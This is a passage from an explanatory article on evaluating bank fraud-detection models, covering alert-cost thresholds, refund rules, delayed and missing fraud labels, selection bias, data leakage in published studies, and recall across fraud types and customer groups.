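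Hand counts payments up to the first correct alarm on an account, so any earlier frauds count as missed. He criticises a large credit firm for counting accounts instead and treating an account as flagged if any of its payments raised an alarm. With that method, a firm can bring the chance of flagging an account as close to 100% as it likes by checking enough payments. The method also ignores how long detection took.

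The two criteria can favour different models. Suppose an alert costs €10 and a missed fraud €500, so that *k* is 50, and two models search the same 2,000 frauds:

| Model | Alerts | Frauds missed | Cost of alerts | Fraud losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 1,000 | €20,000 | €500,000 | €520,000 |
| B | 2,000 | 1,200 | €20,000 | €600,000 | €620,000 |
| A | 10,000 | 700 | €100,000 | €350,000 | €450,000 |
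| B | 10,000 | 400 | €100,000 | €200,000 | €300,000 |

Model A is better at finding the most obvious frauds, and B is better further down the list of alerts. A bank that can check only 2,000 alerts should choose A, but one that can check either 2,000 or 10,000 should choose B and check 10,000. The extra 8,000 checks cost €80,000 and reduce losses by €300,000 compared with A at 2,000 alerts. A bank that treats its staffing as fixed may therefore be accepting fraud losses that would cost less to prevent.

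### Who pays for a missed fraud

A bank that considers only its own accounts will set *L* to the amount it expects to lose, which depends on how much of the loss it has to bear. Suppose a customer is about to send £1,000 to a scammer and a false alarm costs £10. The bank's threshold is 1% if it would have to refund all of the money and 2% if it would have to refund half. If it would have to refund nothing, *L* is zero and the threshold rises to 100%, so the bank has no financial reason to stop the payment. The customer's loss before any refund is £1,000 in all three cases.

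Since October 2024, UK law has required banks to reimburse consumers who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer (authorised fraud), up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that collect money from scams. The sending bank may deduct up to £100 and may refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, though vulnerable customers have more protection.

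Loss figures alone cannot show whether the scheme works. UK losses from authorised fraud were still rising in its second year, but they might have risen more without it. Total losses also do not show how many victims got their money back. A proper evaluation would examine refunds and estimate how the rules changed what banks and customers did, including whether customers became less careful. The banks argue that others should share responsibility. UK Finance wants stronger obligations on technology and telecommunications firms, according to Business Quarter, and its annual report says two-thirds of authorised scams begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026).

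EU law already requires banks to refund most unauthorised payments but gives scam victims much less protection. The European Parliament and member states provisionally agreed on the Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. It would make banks refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank, provided that the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. Online platforms that knew of fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate banks. The rules would apply after a transition period. They cover fewer scams than the UK scheme, so a European bank's *L* would still depend heavily on how the criminal deceived the customer. For example, the bank could lose the full amount if the criminal posed as the bank but might lose nothing in a romance scam.

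In the US, Regulation E limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or access code within two business days is liable for at most $50, with higher limits for later reports. A transfer counts as unauthorised if a criminal tricks someone into revealing a password and then makes the transfer, but Regulation E generally gives no right to a refund if the victim is tricked into making it. Two similar deceptions can therefore have very different values of *L*. Some victims sue their banks instead. PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that employees of the bank PNC missed warning signs of a $390,000 scam during two transactions on consecutive days.

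Regulators can also push banks to stop more fraud than the banks' own costs would justify. In December 2026, Ireland's regulator called on banks to shield customers better from scams, as The Irish Times reported in *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026). The share of people in Ireland who said they had been victims of fraud rose from 3.9% in 2019 to more than 10% in 2025.

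### How far to push recall

The case for high recall is strongest for large transfers. The average fraudulent transfer in Europe is €2,155. If a false alarm costs €10, the threshold for raising an alarm is a fraud probability of less than 0.5%, and stopping one fraud is worth disturbing more than 200 genuine customers. The amount stolen also leaves out the victim's distress and any later frauds that an early alarm would have prevented.

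Small card payments are different. Höppner and colleagues measure a model's savings as the fraudulent money it catches minus the cost of all its alerts, divided by the total amount of fraud. If alerts cost nothing, this is simply the value detection rate. Consider again the model with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, applied to a million payments at €10 an alert:

| Fraud rate | Average fraud | Money caught | Cost of alerts | Savings |
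|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | €500 | €800,000 | €65,900 | 73% |
| 1 in 500 | €76 | €121,600 | €65,900 | 37% |
| 1 in 6,500 | €76 | €9,400 | €51,200 | −358% |

The last row uses figures close to the averages for European cards. The model still catches four frauds in five, but its alerts cost more than five times as much as the fraud they stop. A manager who looked only at recall would see no difference between the three cases. Raising the threshold would reduce recall but save the bank money.

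Fraud also gets harder to stop as detection improves. Hand's rule of thumb is that the first half of fraud is easy to stop, the next quarter takes as much effort as the first half, as does the next eighth, and so on. Suppose a bank faces €10 million of fraud and each round of effort costs €1 million. The first three rounds save €5 million, €2.5 million and €1.25 million. A fourth would save only €625,000, so the bank should stop after the third and accept the remaining €1.25 million of losses. The rule is approximate rather than measured, but it explains why stopping 99% of fraud could cost far more than stopping 90%.

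### When a false alarm costs more than €10

A case at Bank of America shows how much harm false alarms can do. The bank issued the prepaid cards on which California and several other states paid unemployment benefits, and fraud against these programmes surged during the pandemic. In autumn 2020, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the bank replaced reasonable investigations of customers' fraud reports with an automated filter based on a simple set of flags. If a customer's report triggered the filter, the bank could reject the claim and freeze the account. Some people who had lost money to a thief therefore lost access to the rest of their benefits too.

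In July 2022 the Bureau fined the bank $100 million, and another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it $125 million. They also ordered it to compensate customers, which the Bureau expected to cost hundreds of millions of dollars more. The filter was a set of rules, not a machine-learning model, but a model with a badly chosen threshold could do the same harm.

A bank should therefore set *c* separately for each action and customer. A text message asking someone to confirm a purchase might cause €1 worth of annoyance, while freezing the only account that pays for a family's food might do €300 of harm. For a potential loss of €500, sending the text is worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above 0.2%, but freezing the account is worthwhile only if it is above 37.5%. A bank that used a single threshold for both would send too few messages or freeze too many accounts.

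### Do some customers face more false alarms?

A well-calibrated model can still stop genuine payments more often in one group of customers than in another. Suppose two groups each make 100,000 payments. In the first group, 1,000 payments have a 10% chance of fraud, in the second 4,000 do, and the rest carry almost no risk. If the bank stops every payment with a fraud risk above 5%, it stops 900 genuine payments in the first group and 3,600 in the second, so the false-positive rates are 0.9% and 3.6%. The scores are accurate for both groups, but a genuine payment in the second is four times as likely to be stopped because more of that group's genuine payments resemble fraud.

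Unusual but legitimate behaviour could have a similar effect. Models compare payments with a customer's history, which is short for someone who has just moved to the country and misleading for someone who has just lost a job or separated from a partner. Phone checks can create other difficulties. Claire Maillet wrote in the Public Sector Counter Fraud Journal (2025) about conflicts between fraud controls and customers who stammer. Published false-alarm rates by customer group are scarce, so it is hard to tell how large such differences are at real banks. A bank would need to know which customers belong to each group to measure them, and it may not hold data on disability or ethnicity.

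## Why can a bank not see every fraud its model misses?

In a bank's records, a missed fraud looks the same as a genuine payment until someone reports it, which can take months or never happen. Blocked payments leave no evidence of whether they were fraudulent, and investigators spend their time on payments the model has already flagged. Most of these gaps make the model's recall look higher than it is.

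### Reports that arrive late

*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the label delay for payments that Ant handled in April and May 2026. Of the fraud reports that had reached the firm by 26 October, about 66% arrived within 30 days of the payment, 86% within 60 days, 94% within 90 and 98% within 120. The slowest 1% took more than 135 days. The true delays are probably a little longer, because the calculation leaves out reports that had not arrived by that date.

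Delay would matter less if it affected caught and missed frauds equally. But an investigator can confirm a flagged fraud the same day, while a missed fraud has to wait for the customer to notice it. Take the model that catches 1,600 of 2,000 frauds. If investigators confirm all 1,600 at once and reports of the other 400 arrive at Ant's pace, measured recall starts at 100% and sinks towards the true 80%:

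| Days since the payments | Missed frauds reported | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 30 | 262 | 85.9% |
| 60 | 343 | 82.3% |
| 90 | 376 | 81.0% |
| 120 | 393 | 80.3% |

The latest month will therefore tend to look best. To compare January with June, a bank should measure both after the same number of days. It can also scale up the early reports by the share that normally arrives by that point, though *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that this fails if customers start to report faster or slower.

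Waiting for labels means the results are out of date when they arrive. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the online payment firm Stripe, Manapat described leaving a 60-day buffer for labels to come in. A model due to launch at the end of December would be tested on payments from October. If fraud reports arrived at the same pace as at Ant, about 14% would still be missing after 60 days.

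### Frauds that nobody reports

If the model misses a fraud and the customer never reports it, the bank will not find out, however long it waits. A cardholder may overlook an €8 purchase among 50 others, and a scam victim may feel ashamed or still believe that the investment is real. Suppose a model catches 1,600 of the 2,000 frauds the bank knows about and misses another 100 that nobody reports. The bank would measure the model's recall as 80%, but its true recall would be 1,600 out of 2,100, or 76%. The bank could not work out the size of this error from its own records.

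False reports have the opposite effect, making measured recall too low. Some customers dispute purchases they made, and if the bank believes them, it counts those genuine payments as missed frauds.

### Payments that never went through

Suppose a bank blocks 100,000 payments in a month, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and lets another 6,000 frauds through. Its recall, the share of all frauds that it blocks, is 24,000 / 30,000, or 80%. The bank eventually hears about most of the 6,000 frauds it let through, but it cannot know how many of the blocked payments were fraudulent. If it counts them all as frauds, it gets a recall of 100,000 / 106,000, or 94%. If it leaves them out, its data contains only the frauds it missed, and it gets a recall of zero.

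*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that counting every blocked payment as a fraud also puts false alarms into the training data as frauds when the bank retrains the model. If the model wrongly blocks many payments by young customers, the next model will overestimate fraud among young customers. The paper concludes that firms must address this problem before they can be sure that a system treats groups fairly. However, it assumes that the bank always finds out eventually whether an approved payment was fraudulent, which isn't so when frauds go unreported.

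Leaving blocked payments out of the training data can also make the next model worse. In Manapat's account, a model trained a year after the first one, with the same method and the same amount of data, did much worse both in testing and on live payments. The first model had been blocking fraud all year, so the frauds it was best at recognising were missing from the data the second model learned from. Manapat did not think criminals' changing methods could explain such a sharp drop.

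### Checking only what the model flagged

Investigators' verdicts are the fastest labels a bank has, but investigators hardly ever look at a payment that the model did not flag. Recall measured from these verdicts alone would therefore be close to 100%. Customers' reports add some of the missed frauds, but measured recall is still too high because a professional phones the customer about a flagged fraud, while an unflagged one is found only if the customer notices it. Investigators also check a card's other payments, which uncovers more missed frauds on cards where the model has already caught one, but none on cards where it missed them all.

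Tax and colleagues note that investigators may also overlook a fraud because they are short of time or because the criminal has hidden it well. The bank then records a correct alert as a false alarm, which lowers the model's measured recall and precision. The same happens when a scam victim assures the investigator that the payment is fine.

### Why the existing system has an unfair advantage

A bank that wants to replace its fraud system can run the new one silently alongside the old one and count the frauds each detects. Hand and Crowder (2012), in *Overcoming selectivity bias in evaluating new fraud detection systems*, showed that this comparison tends to favour the old system. They studied revolving credit, such as credit cards, where an account can suffer repeated fraud. The bank closes an account when the existing system detects fraud, but takes no action when the proposed system does.

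Suppose thieves try to make two payments on each of 1,000 stolen cards, and two systems each have an independent 50% chance of spotting any one payment. The bank closes a card only when the existing system spots a payment on it. The existing system catches 500 cards at the first payment and 250 of the remaining 500 at the second, for a total of 750. The new system also spots 500 cards at the first payment. But the bank has already closed half of the 500 that the new system missed, so only 250 of them have a second payment for it to check. It spots 125 of those, for a total of 625. The new system appears to catch 62.5% of cards against 75% for the existing one, although it would have caught just as many if the bank had been closing cards based on its alerts instead.

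Hand and Crowder developed formal estimators that compare the two systems without this bias, and assessed its size. In the made-up example, simple arithmetic is enough. The new system caught half of the first payments and half of the second payments it checked, so on its own it should catch 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, of cards. This assumes the closed cards would have been no easier for it than the ones that stayed open. In practice the same cards are probably hard for both systems, so the cards that stay open would be unusually hard and this correction would still underrate the new system.

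Lenders face a bias in the other direction when they compare an old and a new credit score using only applicants whom the old score accepted. Applicants with poor old scores are missing, so the old score distinguishes less well among those who remain and looks worse than it is. Hand and Adams (2011) examined this bias in *Selection Bias in Credit Scorecard Evaluation*, using loan data from a major UK bank. The old model was slightly better across all the test applicants, with an AUC of 0.681 against 0.676 for the new one. Among the 80% with the best old scores, it appeared worse, at 0.633 against 0.661.

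A bank could make the lenders' mistake with fraud by comparing a new model with the old one only on payments that the old one let through. The old model missed every fraud among those payments, so the new model will almost always look better.

### Letting some suspected fraud through

The most direct way to find out how many blocked payments were fraudulent is to let a random sample of them through. Suppose the bank that blocks 100,000 payments a month lets through 1% of them, and 240 of these 1,000 payments turn out to be fraudulent. Each sampled payment represents 100 blocked ones, so about 24,000 of the 100,000 were frauds. Adding the 6,000 known misses gives about 30,000 frauds in total, so estimated recall is 24,000 / 30,000, or 80%.

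Manapat described this method at Stripe, with a made-up example in which 5% of the payments pass. Manapat had already presented the idea in 2015, and in 2018 another Stripe engineer, Nathan, listed it in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* among the solutions to three major problems the firm had faced in building its fraud system.

The chance of passing does not have to be the same for every payment. If payment *i* has a chance *q*ᵢ of passing, the bank gives it a weight of 1/*q*ᵢ. Then

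estimated recall = *W* / (*W* + *M*)

where *W* is the total weight of the passed payments that prove fraudulent, and *M* is the number of known frauds that scored below the threshold. Manapat recommends letting through more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. This reduces fraud losses but makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 60,000 of the blocked payments score just above the threshold and 10% of them are frauds, while the other 40,000 have high scores and 45% of them are frauds:

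| | Equal chances | More near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing, just above the threshold | 1% | 1.5% |
| Chance of passing, high scores | 1% | 0.25% |
| Payments let through | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frauds let through | 240 | 135 |
| 95% margin on recall | ±1.8 points | ±2.8 points |

The recall estimate can become useless if some payments have a tiny chance of passing. Stripe tracked its recall over a rolling 90-day window, and the first results varied widely because single payments with enormous weights entered or left the window. In the example, one extra fraud with a weight of 10,000 would raise estimated recall from 80% to 85%. *PinSieve* (2026), a paper about screening online content, uses the same kind of weighting and caps the extreme weights. Capping makes the estimate steadier but biases it, because the capped items no longer count for all the items they represent.

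Repeated attempts cause a different problem. A thief whose payment fails will often try the same card again, perhaps ten times in a row. If the bank makes a new random choice to pass or block each attempt, the thief is much more likely to get a payment through than the stated chance implies, and the weights are wrong. Manapat's solution is to treat the whole checkout session as one event and either pass or block all of it.

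With random passing, the bank still has to wait months for customers to report frauds, and it still doesn't see the frauds they never report. These make the estimate of recall too high if customers fail to report a larger share of the frauds the model misses than of those it flags. This may well happen, because a fraud that the model scores as normal may look normal to the customer too. If the unreported share were the same on both sides of the threshold, *W* and *M* would shrink in proportion and the estimate wouldn't change.

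### Who pays for the experiment?

Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for deliberate fraud losses. Letting through 240 card frauds at the European average of €76 would cost about €18,000. The experiment would also spare 760 genuine customers a refusal, which would save €7,600 if each false alarm costs €10 and bring the net cost below €11,000. That seems reasonable for a bank that loses about €450,000 a month to the frauds it misses. The same experiment on bank transfers, where the average fraud is €2,155, would let through more than €500,000 in fraud.

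The harder problem with letting suspicious payments through at random is that the bank may be risking other people's money. In online card fraud the shop often bears the loss, as Manapat explains, so a payment firm that lets suspicious purchases through risks its merchants' money unless it repays them. A bank customer will usually get a refund for an unauthorised payment but may still spend a worrying week without the money, and the thief keeps the proceeds. With scams, the victim could lose their savings because the bank randomly chose not to intervene. It is hard to see how a bank could justify this to a customer who never agreed to take part, especially where the law does not guarantee a refund.

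A bank can limit the harm from letting suspicious payments through by using only small card payments and refunding any losses automatically. It then learns nothing about larger payments or transfers, because weighting the results cannot make up for payments that had no chance of being let through. Tax and colleagues mention subtler policies that more often let through payments with a low expected cost or an uncertain score. Tocker (2022), writing from Meta in *Virtual Control Group*, says that product or regulatory constraints often rule out letting any suspicious activity through.

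The bank could instead keep the payments blocked and ask a random sample of the customers whether they made them. This is much easier to defend, and it should work fairly well for stolen cards, though not for scams. Tocker also objects that manual checks need many staff and give very unreliable labels.

Tocker's own proposal needs neither calls nor deliberate losses. It fits a statistical model to the payments that went through, uses it to estimate the risk of each blocked payment, and finds the ten approved payments with the closest estimates. It then uses the share of frauds among those matches to estimate the share among the blocked payments. In a test on 284,807 European card payments, the estimated share was off by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 points for a common method that matches payments by their chance of being blocked.

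The test was probably easier than real conditions. Tocker simulated blocking with a simple model that used only four features, and that model must have let through many frauds that resembled the blocked ones. A bank's full model would leave fewer such matches, and might leave none for the most blatant frauds. In simulations where the statistical model had the wrong form, the 95% intervals from this kind of matching contained the true value only about three-quarters of the time.

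### Checking payments the model did not rank highest

Investigators can look for fraud the model misses, without letting any extra fraud through, by spending a few of their daily checks on payments that it did not rank highest. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of insurance claims, argues that an insurer that always investigates the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud, because it never tests its belief that the other claims are honest. The paper recommends choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to their estimated risk. *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (2019) describes a similar 2018 study of card payments, in which Soemers and colleagues argued that this kind of exploration is essential for keeping up with changes in behaviour.

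A large test gave discouraging results. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) used 12 million card payments made over 60 days, supplied by the payment processor Worldline. They simulated investigators who could check 100 payments a day. In the standard version, the investigators checked the 100 payments with the highest scores. In the exploratory versions, five of the 100 checks went to other payments, chosen at random, because they were statistically unusual, or because the model's prediction was uncertain. The simulation retrained the model each day on the new labels.

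None of the exploratory versions beat the standard one on the precision of the top 100 alerts. Choosing the five payments at random or because they were unusual made precision significantly worse. Carcillo and colleagues attribute these results to the rarity of fraud and the small number of exploratory checks, and their data support this explanation. Only 0.35% of the cases that their card-level model scored close to 0.5 were frauds. At that rate, five checks a day would find about one fraud in 60 days.

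A simpler method worked better. Each day the researchers took 1,000 random payments that nobody had checked, labelled them all as genuine and added them to the training data. Precision rose by 5.84%. Investigators see mostly suspicious payments, so their labels provide little information about ordinary ones, which the random payments supplied. When the researchers also used five checks a day on uncertain payments, the improvement was slightly smaller, at 5.15%. In a separate test that counted cards instead of payments, the random "genuine" labels improved precision by 3.21%, and exploration again added nothing.

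These results concern how to find more fraud among the top 100 alerts. Carcillo and colleagues did not measure whether exploration helps to estimate how much fraud a model misses, so it may still be useful for that. Labelling random payments as genuine cannot help with that estimate, because the method records any frauds among them as genuine too. At a fraud rate of about 0.2%, there would be about two frauds in each day's 1,000 payments.

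Measuring missed fraud by random checks would take far more staff than any bank has. In the earlier example of a million payments, the model let through 993,410, including 400 frauds. Investigators would have to check about 250,000 of these at random to find 100 frauds. The bank could reduce the number of checks by sampling payments just below the threshold more heavily and weighting the results, as *PinSieve* does with its random audits of approved content. But a fraud with a very low score would still be unlikely to turn up, and if it did, its large weight would make the estimate unstable.

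## What can tests on past payments show before launch?

A bank can run a new model on past payments already labelled as fraudulent or legitimate and count how many of the frauds it would have caught. The test puts no customer's money at risk. But it gives a fair forecast only if the model uses only information that was available when each payment was made, and many published tests don't meet this condition.

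### An out-of-time test, step by step

An out-of-time test uses payments made after all those in the model's training data. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system* chapter gives a small example with simulated card payments. The model learns from 67,240 payments made from 25 to 31 July 2018. The test skips the following week, and the model scores 58,264 payments from 8 to 14 August, of which 385 are fraudulent.

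The gap represents the label delay. On 8 August a real bank would not yet know which of the past week's payments were fraudulent, so it could not train a model on them. The Handbook calls a delay of exactly one week "simplistic", but says most labels arrive within that time. Fraud reports take much longer to reach Ant, so a three-month gap would be more realistic there.

Suppose a bank with a three-month label delay wants to launch a model on 1 January. The latest month with nearly complete labels is September. The bank could run three rounds:

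| Round | Train on | Gap | Test on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November–March | April–June | July |
| 2 | December–April | May–July | August |
| 3 | January–May | June–August | September |

In each round, the bank trains a new model with the same method and measures it on the test month. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Validation strategies* chapter calls this prequential validation. Running several rounds lets the bank see how much the results vary, as well as their average. If recall was 82%, 71% and 78%, the bank should not count on 78% in January. For the launch, the bank trains the model once more, on payments from May to September, so the live model starts three months after its training data ends, as the test models did.

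Developers usually compare many versions of a model, and they need to choose between them using payments that were not in the training data. In the Handbook's simulation, a decision tree up to 50 levels deep ranked its training payments perfectly, with an average precision of 1.000, but scored only 0.309 on the test week. A six-level tree scored 0.662 in training and 0.588 on the test week, the highest test score of any depth.

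The measure used to choose a model also matters. In an earlier week set aside for this, a three-level tree had the highest average precision, and it later scored a respectable 0.562. The 50-level tree had the highest area under the ROC curve.

### Why a random split flatters the model

Many researchers split their payments at random, putting perhaps a quarter in the test set, so the model trains on some payments made after the ones it is tested on. Suppose criminals open a fake ticket shop on 10 September. In an out-of-time test on September's payments, the training data includes no payments to the shop. After a random split, it includes about three-quarters of them, with their labels. The model can then easily catch the rest, but it won't have labelled examples from the next fake shop when that one opens.

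Stolen cards cause a similar problem. If a thief makes ten payments on one card, a random split has a 94% chance of putting at least one in each of the training and test sets. The model may then recognise the card or the thief's habits instead of learning what fraud looks like. Splitting by date helps, but a series of frauds can start in the training period and continue into the test period. This is one reason the Handbook removes cards from the test once the bank would have known about their earlier frauds. Removing every card that appears in both periods would make the test less realistic, because a live model also scores many cards that it saw in training.

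Features can also contain information from after the payment. One useful feature is the share of a shop's recent payments that turned out to be fraudulent. If a developer calculates it from today's labels, its value for a payment on 10 September will include frauds that customers reported in November. A field showing whether the card is blocked would be even worse, because the bank may have blocked the card after finding the fraud. To avoid this, a bank has to calculate each feature from what it knew at the time of the payment, so it needs a record of when each label arrived.

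Data leakage is an error in which a test gives the model information it should not have. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that most learning algorithms proposed for fraud detection rely on unrealistic assumptions, particularly about how and when labels arrive.

### Artificial frauds in the test set

Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, deliberately made one of these errors to show how much it could improve the results. They applied SMOTE, which generates artificial frauds, before splitting the ULB data, a public set of 284,807 European card payments with 492 frauds. Fully balancing the data requires about 577 artificial frauds for every real one, so splitting them afterwards fills the test set with near-copies of frauds in the training set.

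One of the simplest neural networks, with no hidden layer, achieved a recall of 93.9% and a precision of 97.6%. Adding a hidden layer of 16 neurons raised recall to 99.9%. Hayat and Magnier also reviewed published methods for the same data and found that many had, or probably had, balanced the data before splitting it. Two of these reported a recall of 100%.

They did not repeat the experiment in the correct order, so their results alone do not show how much the leakage contributed. Popova and Gardi (2025), in another paper called *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, come close to making that comparison. They split the ULB data first and trained a network on a balanced training set. They tested it on the untouched test set, which had 123 real frauds, and on a balanced version whose artificial frauds they apparently made from the test frauds alone.

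| Test of a neural network | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial frauds made before the split (Hayat and Magnier) | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Balanced test set made after the split (Popova and Gardi) | 85.3% | 99.9% |
| Untouched test set (Popova and Gardi) | 82.1% | 60.8% |

The first two rows suggest that leakage added about 15 percentage points to recall, although the two networks differed in size and the estimate is rough. The last two rows differ in precision mainly because fraud is far more common in the balanced test set. The network raised about 65 false alarms in each test, but it caught 101 frauds in the untouched set and about 60,600, nearly all of them artificial, in the balanced one. XGBoost's precision was 99.2% on the balanced set and 16.5% on the untouched one.

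Developers should therefore split the data first and add artificial frauds only to the training set. The benefit may then be small. In *Impact of Sampling Techniques and Data Leakage on XGBoost Performance*, Kabane (2024) applied SMOTE after the split. Recall rose from 91.5% to 92.5%, while precision fell from 96.5% to 93%. These figures appear to be averages over frauds and genuine payments. If so, recall on the frauds alone rose from about 83% to about 85%.

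### Two papers from 2026

Prashanth, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of bank transaction fraud using TabNet*, report 97.39% accuracy for TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. Their data, which they describe as real Indian bank transactions, came from the data-science website Kaggle and contained 62,248 genuine payments and 3,287 frauds. The test departs from almost every step above:

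- They used SMOTE to raise the number of frauds to 62,248 before splitting the data.
- They split the payments into three parts without regard to date, although the data included dates, and left no gap for labels.
- They trained the final model on the whole dataset and then counted its errors on the same data.

The final model caught 58,775 of the 62,248 frauds, a recall of 94.4%, with no false alarms. But 58,961 of the total were artificial, leaving 3,287 real ones. The model missed 3,473 frauds, so it could have produced these results without catching any of the real ones.

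This could plausibly have happened because Prashanth and colleagues turned categories such as device type into numbers, and SMOTE creates artificial frauds with values in between. An artificial fraud might have a device type of 2.4, which no real payment has. A model that flagged only payments with such values would catch nearly all the artificial frauds, raise no false alarms and miss the real frauds. The paper does not count real and artificial frauds separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

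Sometimes the results themselves show that something is wrong with a test set. If a paper gives accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *R* for the same test, missed frauds and false alarms must add up to all the errors, 1 − *A*. The share of payments that are fraudulent is then

*π* = (1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*)

Karthikeyan, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework*, report a recall of 98.6%, a precision of 96.8% and an accuracy of 98.3%. They split the payments by date, and they state that frauds made up less than 1% of the data and that the test set kept its natural imbalance. But the share of frauds in a test set can be calculated from these three measures, and the reported figures give 36%. The figures for the three models that theirs outperformed give 11%, 14% and 16%. A single test set cannot have four different fraud rates,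 so the published figures cannot all be right.

### What the public datasets leave out

Banks rarely publish payment data, so researchers keep returning to a few public datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Fraud rate | Period | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULB | 284,807 card payments | 0.17% | Two days in September 2013 | Card identifiers and the meaning of most features |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 labelled online payments | 3.5% | About six months; released in 2019 | Customer identifiers and the meaning of many features |
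| Bank Account Fraud | Six sets of 1 million account applications | 0.85–1.5%, depending on the month | Eight months; released in 2022 | Payments; all the applications are synthetic |

The ULB data cover only two days, so they cannot support a realistic out-of-time test, which has to allow for labels that arrive weeks late. Researchers also cannot check whether the same card appears in both the ULB training and test sets. In the IEEE-CIS data, which came from the payment firm Vesta, they have to guess which payments belong to the same customer.

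*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Bank Account Fraud datasets. The researchers, mostly at the fraud-detection firm Feedzai, trained a generative model on real applications to a large bank and used it to produce artificial ones. Unlike the ULB data, the datasets include the customer's age, income and employment status, so researchers can test for unfair treatment. But a model that detects fraudulent applications may not be good at detecting fraudulent payments.

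Jesus and colleagues trained on the first six months of data and tested on the last two. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) used the same split on more than 500,000 real applications to a European bank. Splitting by time is much better than splitting at random, but this split leaves no gap between training and testing for fraud labels to arrive. Training on the first four months and testing on the last two would leave a gap of two months.

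Public datasets are useful for comparing methods under identical conditions, if researchers agree on those conditions. The *Summary* of the Fraud Detection Handbook's introduction states that the field has no recognised benchmarks or methods for such comparisons. Recall on any of these datasets is a poor guide to the recall a bank would achieve on its own customers.

### Recall by fraud type and customer group

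An overall recall of 80% may conceal a type of fraud that the model hardly ever catches. Suppose the 2,000 frauds in a test month break down like this:

| Type | Frauds | Caught | Recall | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card details | 1,600 | 1,400 | 87.5% | ±1.6 points |
| Account takeover | 300 | 180 | 60% | ±5.5 points |
| Scams | 100 | 20 | 20% | ±7.8 points |
| All | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% | ±1.8 points |

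If scams rose to 400 a month and nothing else changed, overall recall would drop to 72%, even though the model would still catch the same share of each type of fraud. A bank that knew the recall for each type could predict the drop.

A bank should also compare error rates across customer groups. Genuine payments are plentiful, so false-positive rates by group are easier to measure than recall. Jesus and colleagues trained 100 versions of a boosted-tree model on their main dataset, with thresholds that flagged 5% of honest applicants. The versions that caught the most fraud wrongly flagged people over 50 more than three times as often as younger people. Given the groups' sizes, that is roughly 11% of honest older applicants and 3% of honest younger ones. Fraud was also more common among older applicants, possibly because criminals impersonate older people to get larger credit lines.

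### New frauds, faulty inputs and slow answers

A bank can estimate how well a model would detect an unfamiliar type of fraud by withholding one type from training. It might remove all account takeovers, retrain the model and measure recall on takeovers in the test month. If recall falls from 60% to 50%, the model mostly relies on warning signs that takeovers share with other frauds. If recall falls to 10%, the model needs examples of each new type of fraud to detect it.

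Removing the takeovers from the training data is a fairly easy test of whether the model can detect a new fraud. When a new fraud first appears, the bank's records show the early cases as genuine until someone reports them, so a harder test keeps the takeovers in the training data but labels them as genuine. Both tests may still overestimate how well the model would detect a new fraud, because developers chose its features knowing that takeovers exist.

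Jesus and colleagues provide another kind of stress test, a dataset in which some features help to identify fraud during the six training months but become useless in the last two, as might happen when criminals learn to avoid detection. Models did much worse on it than on a similar dataset where those features stayed useful. The models that did best on the main dataset were not always the best on the datasets that changed over time. Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets would have hidden the problem by mixing early and late months.

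Tests on past payments can also show how faulty inputs affect a model. A bank can replay the payments with the device information missing, or with amounts in cents instead of euros, and measure how far recall falls. XGBoost accepts missing values because it learns during training which branch of each tree they should follow, as Kabane explains. But if device information was never missing in the training data, the model could not have learned which branch to follow without it. Tax and colleagues list automated data validation among the ways to make models more reliable. Such checks could catch an amount 100 times too large before the model scores it.

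A model that scores payments before authorisation also has to return each score in time, and its average speed is a poor guide to how often it will be late. The European bank handles 4.2 million card payments a day and has a limit of 200 milliseconds. If the model missed that limit for only 1% of payments, the bank would have to decide 42,000 payments a day without a score. The bank should therefore replay the payments from its busiest hour at full speed and look at the slowest responses.

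### What does a 65% gain in recall mean?

The firms that build large pre-trained payment models usually test them on private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. PRAGMA's 64.7% gain in recall at Revolut could be modest or spectacular, depending on the undisclosed starting value:

| Old recall | New recall | Reduction in missed frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.5% | 7% |
| 30% | 49.4% | 28% |
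| 60% | 98.8% | 97% |

PRAGMA's recall was 64.7% higher than the earlier model's. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so the earlier model's recall was at most 100 / 1.647, or 61%. The number of payments a model flags equals the number of frauds it catches divided by its precision. If PRAGMA's 16.7% gain in precision comes from the same test, PRAGMA flagged 1.647 / 1.167, or 1.41, times as many payments as the earlier model. Some of the extra recall may therefore come from flagging more payments. The earlier model could also have flagged more with a lower threshold, although its precision would probably have fallen.

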